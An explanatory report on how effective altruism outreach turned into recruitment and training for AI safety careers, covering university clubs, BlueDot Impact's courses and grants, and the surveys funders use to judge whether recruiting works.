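# From effective altruism outreach to AI safety recruitment: how specialists are sought, trained and placed

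## How effective altruism recruited people, and how AI became its main subject

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, founded around 2011, whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good and then act on them. In its early years, many members thought mainly about poverty and gave to the charities they judged would save the most lives for a given sum. Over the next decade, a growing number turned to AI safety, meaning research, policy and other work intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. In the movement's own surveys, members' average rating of global poverty as a cause fell steadily after 2015, while their rating of AI risk rose. The averages cannot show whether this shift could reflect members changing their minds, people who cared about poverty leaving while others already interested in AI joined, or both.

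Organisers had designed their recruitment before this change, for a movement with no fixed subject.

### From first contact to a changed career

General outreach, the older method, recruits people to EA as a whole and lets them choose which problem to work on. Organisers picture it as a funnel, in which many people hear of EA through a book, a podcast or a friend, and some of them join a local group, usually at a university. The *EA groups survey 2020*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, received answers from 222 such groups, and roughly thirty new ones had started every year since 2015. The groups ran an introductory course in which participants read set texts and met to discuss them. In the Netherlands, about 60 people finished the course in 2021 and around 400 in 2022.

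After the course, newcomers could go to conferences, called EA Global or EAGx if they were regional, and talk one to one with people already doing the work. Career advice came next, mostly from 80,000 Hours, an organisation named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It later shifted its focus to AI. The last step was an internship, a grant or a job. Personal contact mattered throughout. In its *EA Survey 2020*, Rethink Priorities asked members what had most influenced their ability to do good, and they most often chose contact with other members, the 80,000 Hours website, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups.

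Some people who joined effective altruism (EA) to fight malaria came to work on AI through a series of arguments. The first was that charities differ so much in what they achieve per dollar that a donor does more good by choosing well than by giving slightly more. EA courses applied the same comparison to whole problems, teaching people to rank them by importance, tractability (how much an extra person can achieve) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). The next argument was that if people not yet born count as much as people alive now, a catastrophe that ended humanity would be a far greater loss than any other. The philosopher Toby Ord made that case in *The Precipice* (2020), which student groups handed out, and he judged AI the most likely cause of such a catastrophe in the coming century.

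A newcomer could stop at any of these steps. Someone who gives little weight to future people, or who doubts that anyone can do useful work on AI risk yet, has good reason to keep focusing on malaria.

Aric Floyd followed most of the route from effective altruism to AI safety. In his late teens he searched the web for the most effective charities and found GiveWell. He met the wider movement only in 2020, at an online student summit that a friend had found. Acquaintances who ran the Stanford group asked him to help with community-building at MIT. He was then invited to a 2022 workshop on AI risk, which persuaded him that the subject was important. He now works on videos for 80,000 Hours. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the AI safety research fellowship MATS, began in climate activism, modelled nuclear winter during a physics doctorate in Queensland, and switched to AI after reading *The Precipice*.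 Both men told their stories to Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its staff chose whom to ask, so the stories illustrate the route but don't show how many others dropped out along it.

### Why recruiters wanted a shorter route

One complaint about the funnel was that it was slow. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who did, or wanted to do, what it called longtermist priority work, which included AI safety and pandemic prevention. On average, they had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015. Open Philanthropy estimated that people took two to four years after that first contact to become engaged enough for its advisers to notice them. Part of that delay is the time it takes to get noticed. Still, a student who took three years to settle on AI then needed more years to learn machine learning, which was a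 long time for recruiters who expected very powerful AI within a decade or two.

The other complaint was that recruiting for AI work through general EA outreach was wasteful. An engineer with fifteen years in machine learning has probably never met a campus group, and she doesn't need a view on malaria nets before hearing an argument about the systems she builds. Each extra premise makes it more likely that she will lose interest. Some able people also like the AI argument but dislike EA. Defenders of general outreach replied that the question of how to do the most good attracts other people who would never go to an AI club. They added that if the danger from AI turns out smaller than expected, a movement of people trained to compare problems can move to the next one. This is a fair defence of general outreach as a way to build EA, but it doesn't address the needs of an employer who has to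 hire a security engineer this year.

Targeted outreach recruits people with a specific skill or profession to work on a specific problem. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, teaches writers the fundamentals of AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a newer example, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Both are part of the broader work of field-building, which means recruiting and training people for a field and creating the organisations, courses and events it needs. A shared office also counts if researchers meet their future colleagues there.

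Two further ideas explain why recruiters thought the effort worthwhile. The first is counterfactual impact, meaning what a programme changed compared with what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a worked example. BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. Many were already heading there, so BlueDot's courses did not produce all of those careers. The example assumes that the course made each person about 10% more likely to join. If that means it multiplied their chance of joining by 1.1, about one joiner in eleven would not have joined without it, or about 90 out of 1,000. 80,000 Hours rounds this to nearly 100.

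The result depends on the 10% figure, which was assumed rather than measured. At 1%, the course accounts for about ten careers. The figure can also be negative for a particular recruit, if a programme draws someone away from better work or puts a capable person off with a garbled account of the problem. 80,000 Hours accepts that this happens but thinks it is much rarer than success, while conceding that people who never got involved are hard to survey.

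Heavy-tailed talent is the claim that a few people account for a large share of a field's output. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, advisers gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two with 100. Most respondents received less than 100, and a few received far more. The weights were the advisers' judgments, and Open Philanthropy stressed how rough they were. People who had been around longer tended to score higher, partly because they had had time to do something impressive. If the advisers were right, though, a recruiter does better to seek out one exceptional person than to address a large audience.

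Respondents to the same survey spread credit for impact considerably more evenly across recruiting efforts than Eli Rose and his colleague might have expected. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, his opening report on the results, Rose wrote that they would have found it plausible beforehand for a handful of efforts to have had more than a hundred times the impact of the rest. Credit was more concentrated among student groups, with those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounting for 40 to 55% of all the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind.

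### How large the field has become

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. It puts the growth at 3000% over eight years, or a little over 50% a year.

The two ends of that comparison come from different people's estimates. The 2025 estimate is based on a list of organisations, with a guess at the number of relevant staff at each. It gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The list has errors in both directions. It omits several Chinese institutes, as well as academics and company researchers who do safety work under another name. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put his centre's technical staff at 18, where the list had 10. The list has 25 people at Cambridge's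 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of staff there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the risks in question. Apart Research appears twice. "Over a thousand" is probably right as an order of magnitude, but the annual growth rate is much less reliable.

There is no comparable headcount for 2026, and the nearest recent figure concerns hiring. LinkedIn announced on 1 October 2026 that demand for workers in AI safety had risen 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy and building safeguards into products, so it covers many jobs that EA recruiters would not have counted. The figure also doesn't show how many more people were working in the field, because a rise in vacancies is different from a rise in employment.

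80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI that large language models brought. But it doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building, and it bases this mainly on a survey.

### What the funder's survey measured

In 2023, 329 people in the field answered a survey by Coefficient Giving, which then had a different name. They were asked, among other things, to list without prompts the four influences that had mattered most to their current career, and some named a partner or their own curiosity. The funder reports that 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. 80,000 Hours reports the result as over 60% citing a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path.

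University groups were the most common answer in the survey, named by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%). Another 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Few respondents named programmes designed specifically for AI safety. MATS had 2%, as did the online reading course from which BlueDot grew. Most of the answers described events of 2020 to 2022, when those programmes were new or did not yet exist. The survey is therefore better evidence for the older effective altruism outreach than for the AI safety programmes that people now cite it to support.

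The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some were promising students. The funder found them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. It also asked the questions in its own name, which may have led respondents to think of projects it paid for. Its staff acknowledged these problems and said they try to correct for them when using the results.

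More is known about the methods of the earlier survey, from 2020. Advisers in each area proposed people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and some of those advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200 for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. It received 217 replies (about 89%), so refusals could have distorted the results only slightly. The choice of whom to invite could have distorted them more. Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories" because they contain very little about people who set out towards this work and turned back, or who might have set out under other conditions.

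A survey of people who joined doesn't show how many others were reached by the same recruiting and didn't join. In 2023, 82 respondents named a university group among their main influences. That would be about one in ten if 800 students had passed through such groups, but one in a thousand if 80,000 had, and the survey answers would be the same in either case. Respondents also can't know what they would have done if they had never joined a group. Someone who says that a conference changed her career may be right, or she might have made the same decision a few months later without it. To learn more, a recruiter would have to follow everyone who applied to a programme, including those it turned away, and compare what they went on to do.

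### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its capacity-building team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work related to AI. The field has about 1,100 people, so that is over $130,000 per person, not counting the funder's grants for research or policy. The recipients include 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the conferences) and many student groups.

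Informal estimates put Coefficient Giving's share of all philanthropic money in AI safety well above half, though no exact figure exists. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the area, so they decide which kinds of recruitment exist, and projects that Coefficient Giving won't support have few other sources of funding. Coefficient Giving pays for most of the recruiting and also ran the main survey of whether recruiting works. 80,000 Hours, which cites the survey to encourage more people to go into field-building, is one of its grantees. These ties don't make the survey's findings false, but no outside evaluator has repeated the exercise on the same scale.

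The concentration may ease. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock-market listing by the AI company Anthropic will lead to a surge in donations to AI safety. That would let organisations hire more staff and make it more valuable to have people ready to fill the posts.

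## Student groups at MIT, Harvard and Stanford: separate clubs for AI safety

University groups ranked first in the funder's 2023 survey, and most of them were probably EA groups, since AI safety clubs were then very new. Students founded AI safety clubs at Stanford and Harvard in spring 2022, and MIT had one by that autumn. Each existed alongside an existing EA group. Two of the main organisers, Gabriel Mukobi at Stanford and Kuhan Jeyapragasan at MIT, had previously led Stanford's EA group.

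### Why Stanford's organisers split their club

Over the previous year Stanford's EA group had drifted towards AI. It invited AI researchers to its Monday dinners, held retreats and ran a reading course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Mukobi wrote in *The Tree of Life*, his 2022 plan for the new club, that when the organisers sent mass emails advertising a speaker on AI, they drew students they had never met. Some of these students had heard of the EA introductory course and decided not to apply. Committed EA members who became convinced that AI was the most pressing problem had no obvious way to learn the skills to work on it, and others complained that the group no longer had room for any other cause. The split was meant to let the EA group go back to comparing problems, while the new club recruited people who would never have joined EA.

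Mukobi planned to email the whole university early in the term and offer a one-hour introduction with free food and books. Students who liked it would take a reading course. Those who finished and still seemed promising would get regular one-to-one meetings, weekly working sessions and help finding a job. He calculated that four organisers, each working ten hours a week, could support 64 people in the reading course and 20 core members. A year later he added that the club's first year had been fairly successful but had differed a good deal from the plan.

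He also argued that heavy-tailed talent is not a reason to avoid addressing a large audience, because a wider search finds more of the exceptional people too. He acknowledged that this holds only if some of them would not have found the subject by themselves.

Stanford students had already been running research programmes. In *Community building in effective altruism*, a 2023 panel discussion in Boston, Jeyapragasan recalled an online summer programme with about 70 participants, perhaps too many in his view. One of them was Lennart Heim. Jeyapragasan thought Heim's internship largely started the field of compute governance, which studies how to regulate AI through the computing power it needs. MATS also began as a part-time project of Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours.

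### What the Harvard and MIT clubs offered

Jeyapragasan then moved to Boston, although he was a student at neither Harvard nor MIT. He thought he could do more good there than at Stanford, where he had capable successors. There had been fairly little EA or AI safety activity at MIT for years. He emailed students, gave talks, met people one to one and copied much of the programme from Harvard's club.

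Within one term, a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students grew into two large clubs, according to the organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published late in 2022. More than 230 people applied for the introductory reading course, about 130 enrolled and about 60 were still attending. Smaller courses on AI policy started with 15 people and kept 14. The clubs also paired 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats, attended by 85 people in all, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research. They planned a machine learning bootcamp for January. By March 2023, Harvard's club had 35 members from the two universities and about 50 other students in its fellowship, The Harvard Crimson reported.

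The organisers adapted the reading course from the online one that BlueDot grew out of. Participants did the reading in the room, over a meal, and then discussed it. The organisers found that this led to much better comprehension and discussion, possibly because nobody was rushing to finish the texts beforehand. The version they later released, described in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, has eight two-hour meetings. All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. If the groups that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to replace it before the later groups reached it.

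The groups advertised alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, and only secondarily as a way to do good. They posted in the online channels of advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked members to message their friends. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on this work.

The research programme started so late that most students did little research, and one organiser told a reader that its value lay mostly in training. Far more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers weren't sure why, but suspected the lack of an office, the late start and an aversion at MIT to reading groups. They also found that many participants' favourite sessions were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but these came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left.

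### The comparison at MIT

Jeyapragasan compared the two kinds of outreach in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building. He wrote that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA ones after similar levels of outreach, and that the ratio was higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had significant research experience or had excelled in international olympiads or research competitions joined the AI safety programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. He believed that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same pattern, with slightly lower ratios.

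His summary calls this "experimental data", though nobody ran an experiment and he later calls it anecdotal. He helped run the club that did better. He gives no counts for either side and doesn't explain how the outreach was similar, or whether a student who applied for both a course and a bootcamp counted twice. MIT is also an engineering university, where a technical subject has an advantage.

The year was also unusual because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month. The collapse embarrassed EA because FTX's founder was one of the movement's largest donors. But these events can't explain the whole gap. The 230 applications to the autumn course at Harvard and MIT came in before ChatGPT's release, so many students there were already interested.

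A larger weakness is that Jeyapragasan counted applications rather than how many people went on to careers in AI safety. Many people left the MIT programmes that autumn, so a fivefold lead in applicants may have been a much smaller lead in people who finished, and he doesn't say how many stayed in the EA programmes. His comparison is decent evidence that a technical label attracts more technically skilled students, but it doesn't establish which club sent more people into AI safety work.

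### Whether to recruit under the EA name

Jeyapragasan assumed that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably the most effective way to do good, and asked what a student organiser who agrees should build. He favoured putting extra resources into AI safety clubs while keeping EA groups going.

He also argued that running an AI club requires knowledge of AI, so the job teaches student organisers something they can use in research. This makes it attractive to people who don't want a career in recruitment. Graduate students and professors had engaged much more with the AI safety clubs than with the EA ones.

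He also doubted that recruits needed EA's moral views. In his experience, a large portion of the people working full-time on AI risk, and maybe most, were not motivated mainly by concern for all people, including future generations. Someone who thinks AI may kill her own children has a reason to work on the problem whatever she believes about future generations.

He also thought recent scandals had damaged the name "effective altruism", though less among students at top universities than he had expected, since most of them saw FTX as a story about cryptocurrency. Paid student organisers, rented offices and workshops at large venues also look strange in a club associated with charity. Such spending is easier to explain in a club about technology.

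Jeyapragasan gave several reasons why he might be wrong. AI safety clubs were too new to have a track record. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had joined EA first and switched to AI later, and perhaps a career change needs a strong ethical commitment to last. The argument from self-interest might also fail. One researcher is unlikely to change how AI turns out, so someone who cares mainly about her own future may have better ways to improve it, and may leave when she realises this. The surge of public attention to AI had made outreach less necessary than it was six months earlier. He also worried that the clubs might speed up capabilities work, and noticed that they emphasised careful reasoning less than EA groups did.

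Two people at the Centre for Effective Altruism made the case for EA groups in June 2023. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) agreed that AI safety clubs were promising, but gave the usual argument for general outreach, that it attracts talented people whom an AI club would miss. He added that both kinds of club need excellent organisers, and that if all the best ones chose the same kind, the other would become irrelevant or disappear. He also noted that 42% of respondents to the 2020 survey of people in longtermist work had mentioned local groups. This shows that EA groups mattered to people already in the work, but the survey predates the new clubs, so it doesn't compare the two.

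Gledhill concluded that on campuses with both an EA group and an AI safety club, the EA group gains less by attracting a machine learning student whom the club would have reached anyway, so it should look for other people. Milena Canzler replied that many people come to EA for reasons unrelated to AI and will never suit AI safety work. She asked why funders should support EA in general if they pay for EA groups mainly to get more people into AI safety.

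Jessica McCurdy, the centre's head of groups, wrote a companion to Jeyapragasan's post for student organisers, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023), in which "AIS" means AI safety. She gave reasons for not running an AI safety club but admitted she was fairly confused about which kind of group was more valuable. She mainly advised organisers to do whichever job they would do excellently. An excellent EA group also produces people who work on AI, possibly more than a mediocre AI club would.

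She was cautious about the early successes. The AI safety clubs were about a year old, had very large resources and unusually talented founders, and were at top universities, so other clubs might not repeat their results. She also remembered that EA groups had crowded out almost all the student groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. She thought AI safety clubs might now do the same to EA groups.

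McCurdy also considered which people AI safety needs and where to find them. Theorists might come from a worldwide search for talent, senior researchers from doctoral programmes and project managers from consulting firms. None of these sources was a social club for undergraduates, although she thought the Harvard and MIT clubs made more sense because they were closer to research programmes. An EA group fits a campus more naturally, because many students ask how to make a difference with their careers and few other places help them answer. Her argument is a good one against copying the format of an EA group and changing the subject to AI, but it is weaker against a club that gives students research mentors and technical training.

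Her very rough guess was that, within a year or two, organisers might want to see well-developed AI safety clubs at the top 5 to 15 universities for AI, alongside EA groups focused on comparing problems rather than recruiting as many people as possible.

### Campuses with both clubs

All three universities had both kinds of club by 2023, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of what their members went on to do. The evidence consists of organisers' impressions. In a comment on Jeyapragasan's post, a reader at Carnegie Mellon reported a lot of interest in AI safety there and little overlap between the people who attended AI safety events and EA events.

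The new name brought in people whom EA had missed, but many of the most involved members still had ties to EA. By the time of the Boston panel, Jeyapragasan had come to favour EA groups somewhat more. He had been surprised by how many of the people most involved in the AI safety club had come from EA or joined it afterwards. He thought EA cultivated a rare willingness to take ideas seriously and act on them. That may be right, but EA members also did much of the work of running such clubs and wrote much of what participants read, so anyone who became deeply involved was bound to meet them. Organisers may also have given more time to newcomers who resembled themselves.

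EA groups continued. McCurdy still defended them in a 2024 talk, saying that many talented people saw jobs in EA community building as low-status or risky for their careers. Li reported in *CEA is growing again* (2026) that 25% more people had engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. That total includes much more than student groups, which may have fared differently.

### Kairos and the spread to other universities

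In 2025 the two kinds of club also began to receive their funding through separate organisations. Open Philanthropy had already handed the funding of EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. It now handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that also runs SPAR, a part-time research programme that matches newcomers with mentors online. The original source of the money changed less. *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8's account of attending a workshop that the MIT and Harvard clubs held in 2026, describes such clubs as funded mostly by EA bodies like Open Philanthropy.

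Kairos supports student organisers through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which lasts one term. When it announced the fellowship, Kairos said it would give each group $500 at first, then a budget that the organisers draw up with a mentor's help. Most groups spend the money with a capped payment card, so it doesn't pass through a student's bank account. Selected graduate students can also receive a stipend for their time. Mentors, who have typically run a university group for at least a year, hold an hour-long call with the organiser each week for three weeks, then talk to them less often. Experienced organisers who want only funding can apply for a separate grant. Kairos does not fund EA groups and refers them to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

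Kairos reports that its autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. It says it has supported more than 120 organisers and incubated more than 40 groups, though some of those groups would presumably have started anyway. Open Philanthropy gave an early grant of $886,285 for this work, and Kairos has since raised $50 million for all its programmes. It plans to pay regional organisers who each serve several groups, and to seed new groups at leading universities.

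80,000 Hours reports that most Pathfinder participants have so far gone on to pursue research, although their experience would suit them to field-building. The reasons it gives for the general shortage of field-builders probably apply to them too. A published paper impresses employers outside AI safety more than a well-run course does, and the median technical job pays better. Research also has a fairly clear path of classes and fellowships, while field-building has no standard route. The clubs' design also steers organisers towards research. Jeyapragasan had recommended the clubs partly because organisers would learn enough about AI to move into research, and the 2025 listing for the fellowship promised career guidance from mentors at organisations such as MATS and METR, which tests what AI models can do. If Pathfinder's purpose is to produce researchers, it is succeeding, but each club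 soon needs a new leader, and the field gets fewer of the organisers it has trouble hiring.

Finding founders is difficult too. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. A founder has to learn about AI safety at a university where no club teaches it, hear that support exists and commit a lot of time, usually alone. With funding from Kairos, Chin and Rodskog now look for promising students through social networks and referrals, interview them and help them apply to Pathfinder. They justify this with the 2023 survey, in which most of the university groups were probably EA groups.

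Their list of universities without a club includes the University of Southern California. A student there had helped start one in autumn 2022 and wrote to the Harvard and MIT organisers for advice, because nobody in the club had the organisers' research experience. Unless the list is wrong, that club did not last. McCurdy had feared this would happen to some clubs.

### A recent year at Georgia Tech

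The most detailed recent results come from the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, whose organisers call 2025–26 an outlier year. They received 359 applications for their introductory courses over two terms and accepted about 170 people. By the end, the technical groups had kept about half their participants and the policy groups 85%. More than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs at organisations including MATS, METR and Anthropic. That is roughly one for every eleven people accepted, but some of the 15 had probably joined in earlier years.

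Other efforts achieved little. About 40 people joined a programme of mostly independent technical study, and only two still work with the club. The organisers expect two of six student research projects to produce something publishable. The Georgia Tech organisers now plan to spend less of the course on technical papers and more on why AI safety matters, whereas the Harvard and MIT organisers had wanted to reach the technical material sooner. The two clubs agree about reading. Too many Georgia Tech participants skipped it at home, and the organisers there are considering moving it back into the meetings.

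They have also come to rely more on personal contact than on courses. Almost everyone in the club who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. This suggests that the club persuades few sceptics and mostly finds people who are already interested and helps them act on that interest. One student, Parv, met an organiser at a dinner and was helping to run the club within about a week. He went on to the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR.

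## BlueDot Impact: from a Cambridge reading course to thousands of professionals

The reading course that the Harvard and MIT clubs adapted came from Cambridge, England. According to BlueDot Impact, a handful of people there wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 but could find no courses and few people to talk to, so they started reading groups. In one group, which discussed technical papers, newcomers couldn't follow and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan noticed the problem and began organising a proper introduction within Effective Altruism Cambridge. He had been the organisation's executive director, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022).

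Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum, according to both BlueDot Impact and the archived copy from Ngo. An online round in summer 2021 had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Each week, participants read set texts and then discussed them in small groups, each led by a facilitator who knew the subject.

Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, wrote that the early 2023 course took about 30 hours over eight weeks, including a personal project. The materials for each later week took 80 to 110 minutes. One topic was how people might supervise an AI system whose work they can't easily check. In the seventh week, participants chose between readings on governance and readings on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

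By then the organisers had left the EA group. In August 2022 they founded BlueDot Impact, which said that a separate organisation would let them concentrate on courses. They hoped to help capable people who were already interested in an important problem but wanted support before changing career.

### Fitting the course around a job

In 2022 the organisers still did most of the work by hand. Two people spent two weeks reading 450 applications and offered places to 342 applicants, about three in four. Logistics took one person another three months. The organisers wrote to acquaintances at the last minute to find facilitators, and they didn't know who had done the reading or who had turned up. BlueDot Impact reported that by 2024 software checked applications against set criteria and sorted people into groups. Participants ticked off each reading, and staff broke up groups with poor attendance.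 Trained facilitators worked at least half-time and led five to ten groups each.

This let BlueDot teach more people, but the course was still long. The round reviewed in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) ran from June to October. Two-thirds of participants attended the eighth session, and half completed a project, up from 36% in the March round. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects high-quality.

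BlueDot Impact's main course now takes far fewer weeks than it used to, though not many fewer hours. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours, either over five weeks or in five days. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Each week or day, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call. Someone with a job can finish the course in a week of annual leave.

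In 2022 BlueDot asked applicants for their CVs, their experience of AI safety and their career plans. It now tells them that it doesn't care about their CVs, only about what they will do next, and that recent groups have included lawyers, teachers, engineers and people from medicine. It is hard to know whether an application form can identify drive. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compared staff's selection decisions with whether a facilitator later singled a participant out and whether the participant missed no more than one session. The decisions tended to agree with the facilitators' choices, but staff thought both measures were poor indicators of impact.

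The first participants came largely through EA, and BlueDot still advertised its February 2023 round on the movement's online forum, in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. A post listed on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* shows that by May 2024 it had bought advertisements on DEV, a website for programmers. It has also paid for advertising on LinkedIn. BlueDot later gave up its separate course brands, such as AI Safety Fundamentals, and put everything on one website because, it said, running several sites had divided its technical resources. By then it had trained 3,500 people in 110 countries.

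### What BlueDot gave up, and why

In 2025 BlueDot Impact decided to replace its courses. OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems at length, in December 2024, and its test results surprised even specialists. BlueDot then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and concluded that its courses were not comprehensive enough for the advances in AI it expected. It wanted to train treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders and economists as well as researchers.

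BlueDot organised the new courses around defence in depth, an idea familiar from nuclear engineering, where engineers use several independent safeguards because any one of them may fail. For AI, this means trying to stop people from training dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities in existing models, and limiting what those models can do. Society also has to be able to withstand an attack and adapt to the economic changes that AI brings.

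BlueDot had not carried out the whole plan by early 2026. It had proposed a course in defensive engineering for people who would build resilient infrastructure and emergency systems, but Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* listed only four courses, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

BlueDot was also turning towards people with more experience. Late in 2025 it tried what it called a startup studio, seeking serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent and arguing that past success best predicts future success. Its AGI Strategy course had already attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. For the studio, BlueDot first chose a problem to work on, which was stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic. Staff spent three weeks on it and interviewed more than 50 experts. They then looked for entrepreneurs with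 relevant experience and planned to tell each one why that experience suited the job, who might pay for the work and which experts could help.

Erwan has encouraged others to try this very narrow form of targeted outreach. In *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, MATS's page for his prospective mentees, he suggests projects to win over a single group, such as elite military units, maths olympiad winners or product managers at fast-growing startups.

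Employers gave BlueDot another reason to look for experienced people. According to a post title in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), it asked more than ten AI safety organisations about hiring and found that they most needed people who could "hit the ground running". People can't learn to do that in 25 hours of reading and discussion, so BlueDot has to find those who gained their experience elsewhere.

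### Courses and grants in 2026

By late 2026 BlueDot had trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. It had a staff of 20, planned to reach 50 within a year, had raised $71 million, and had moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. BlueDot lists the following courses, all free.

| Course | Length | Whom it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | 2 hours, without a group | Anyone |
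| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | People of any background; the recommended starting point |
| Frontier AI Governance | 25 hours | Policy professionals, early-career candidates for policy jobs, and technical people considering governance |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Machine learning researchers, software engineers, and policy professionals who need technical depth |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours | Engineers and early researchers who can write code |
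| Biosecurity | 30 hours | Engineers, scientists, policy professionals and entrepreneurs |

BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists the Deep Field Fellowship for people who have decided to work full-time on making AI go well. The fellowship lasts eight weeks in San Francisco and includes flights, housing and food. The five-day Incubator Week is for people in AI safety and neighbouring fields who want to try founding an organisation with a friend or colleague. They can receive up to $200,000.

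BlueDot's grants have grown quickly. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, published in spring 2026, offered up to $10,000 each to people in its own community. By November, BlueDot had made 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. The limit had risen to $20,000, and applicants didn't need to have taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot had also made 19 grants to new projects and 11 to journalists and others covering AI and biological risks. It can't send money to 23 countries, including India and China, which rules out many people an online course can reach.

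The largest sum, $5.3 million, went to 84 people who were changing careers, an average of about $63,000 each. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* are worth between $20,000 and $200,000 and require full-time work. Recipients might produce research that shows employers what they can do, or test whether a new line of work suits them. Applicants must point to something they have recently done, not just an intention to enter the field. Recipients send weekly updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, because it thinks most people have a more direct route. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, an early outline of the scheme, argued that the field was mainly short of suitable people willing to commit fully, rather than of ideas or funding.

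### What became of the 2022 participants

The most detailed evidence on whether the courses change careers comes from BlueDot's study of its 2022 alignment course. In January 2024 BlueDot surveyed former participants, and its staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They judged from the original application forms that 18 of the 342 people accepted were already working on AI safety when the course began. They now counted 123 working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of the group, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

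Staff then looked at the 105 newcomers' applications. In these, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned to do something else or had no career plans. After comparing these people's earlier plans with what they went on to do, BlueDot believed most of the 20 would not have been in the field without the course. In its conclusion, though, it credits the course with all 20.

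The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £7,500 per career change if the course caused 20, and about £14,000 if it caused 11, the smallest number that could be "most" of 20. Either figure would be cheap for a career change, so it matters more whether BlueDot is right to credit the course.

The 123 people BlueDot calls graduates are everyone it offered a place. It didn't know who had attended, so some may have left after a week or two. BlueDot also doesn't report what happened to the 108 applicants it turned down. They would be an imperfect comparison, because staff presumably chose the more promising people, but if a third of them had also found work in AI safety, the course would look much less important.

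BlueDot claims only that the course helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner and do them better. If it brought each of them into the field six months earlier, the field gained about 42 years of work, or roughly one long career, but nobody has measured how much time the course saved.

### How 1,000 alumni fit into the field

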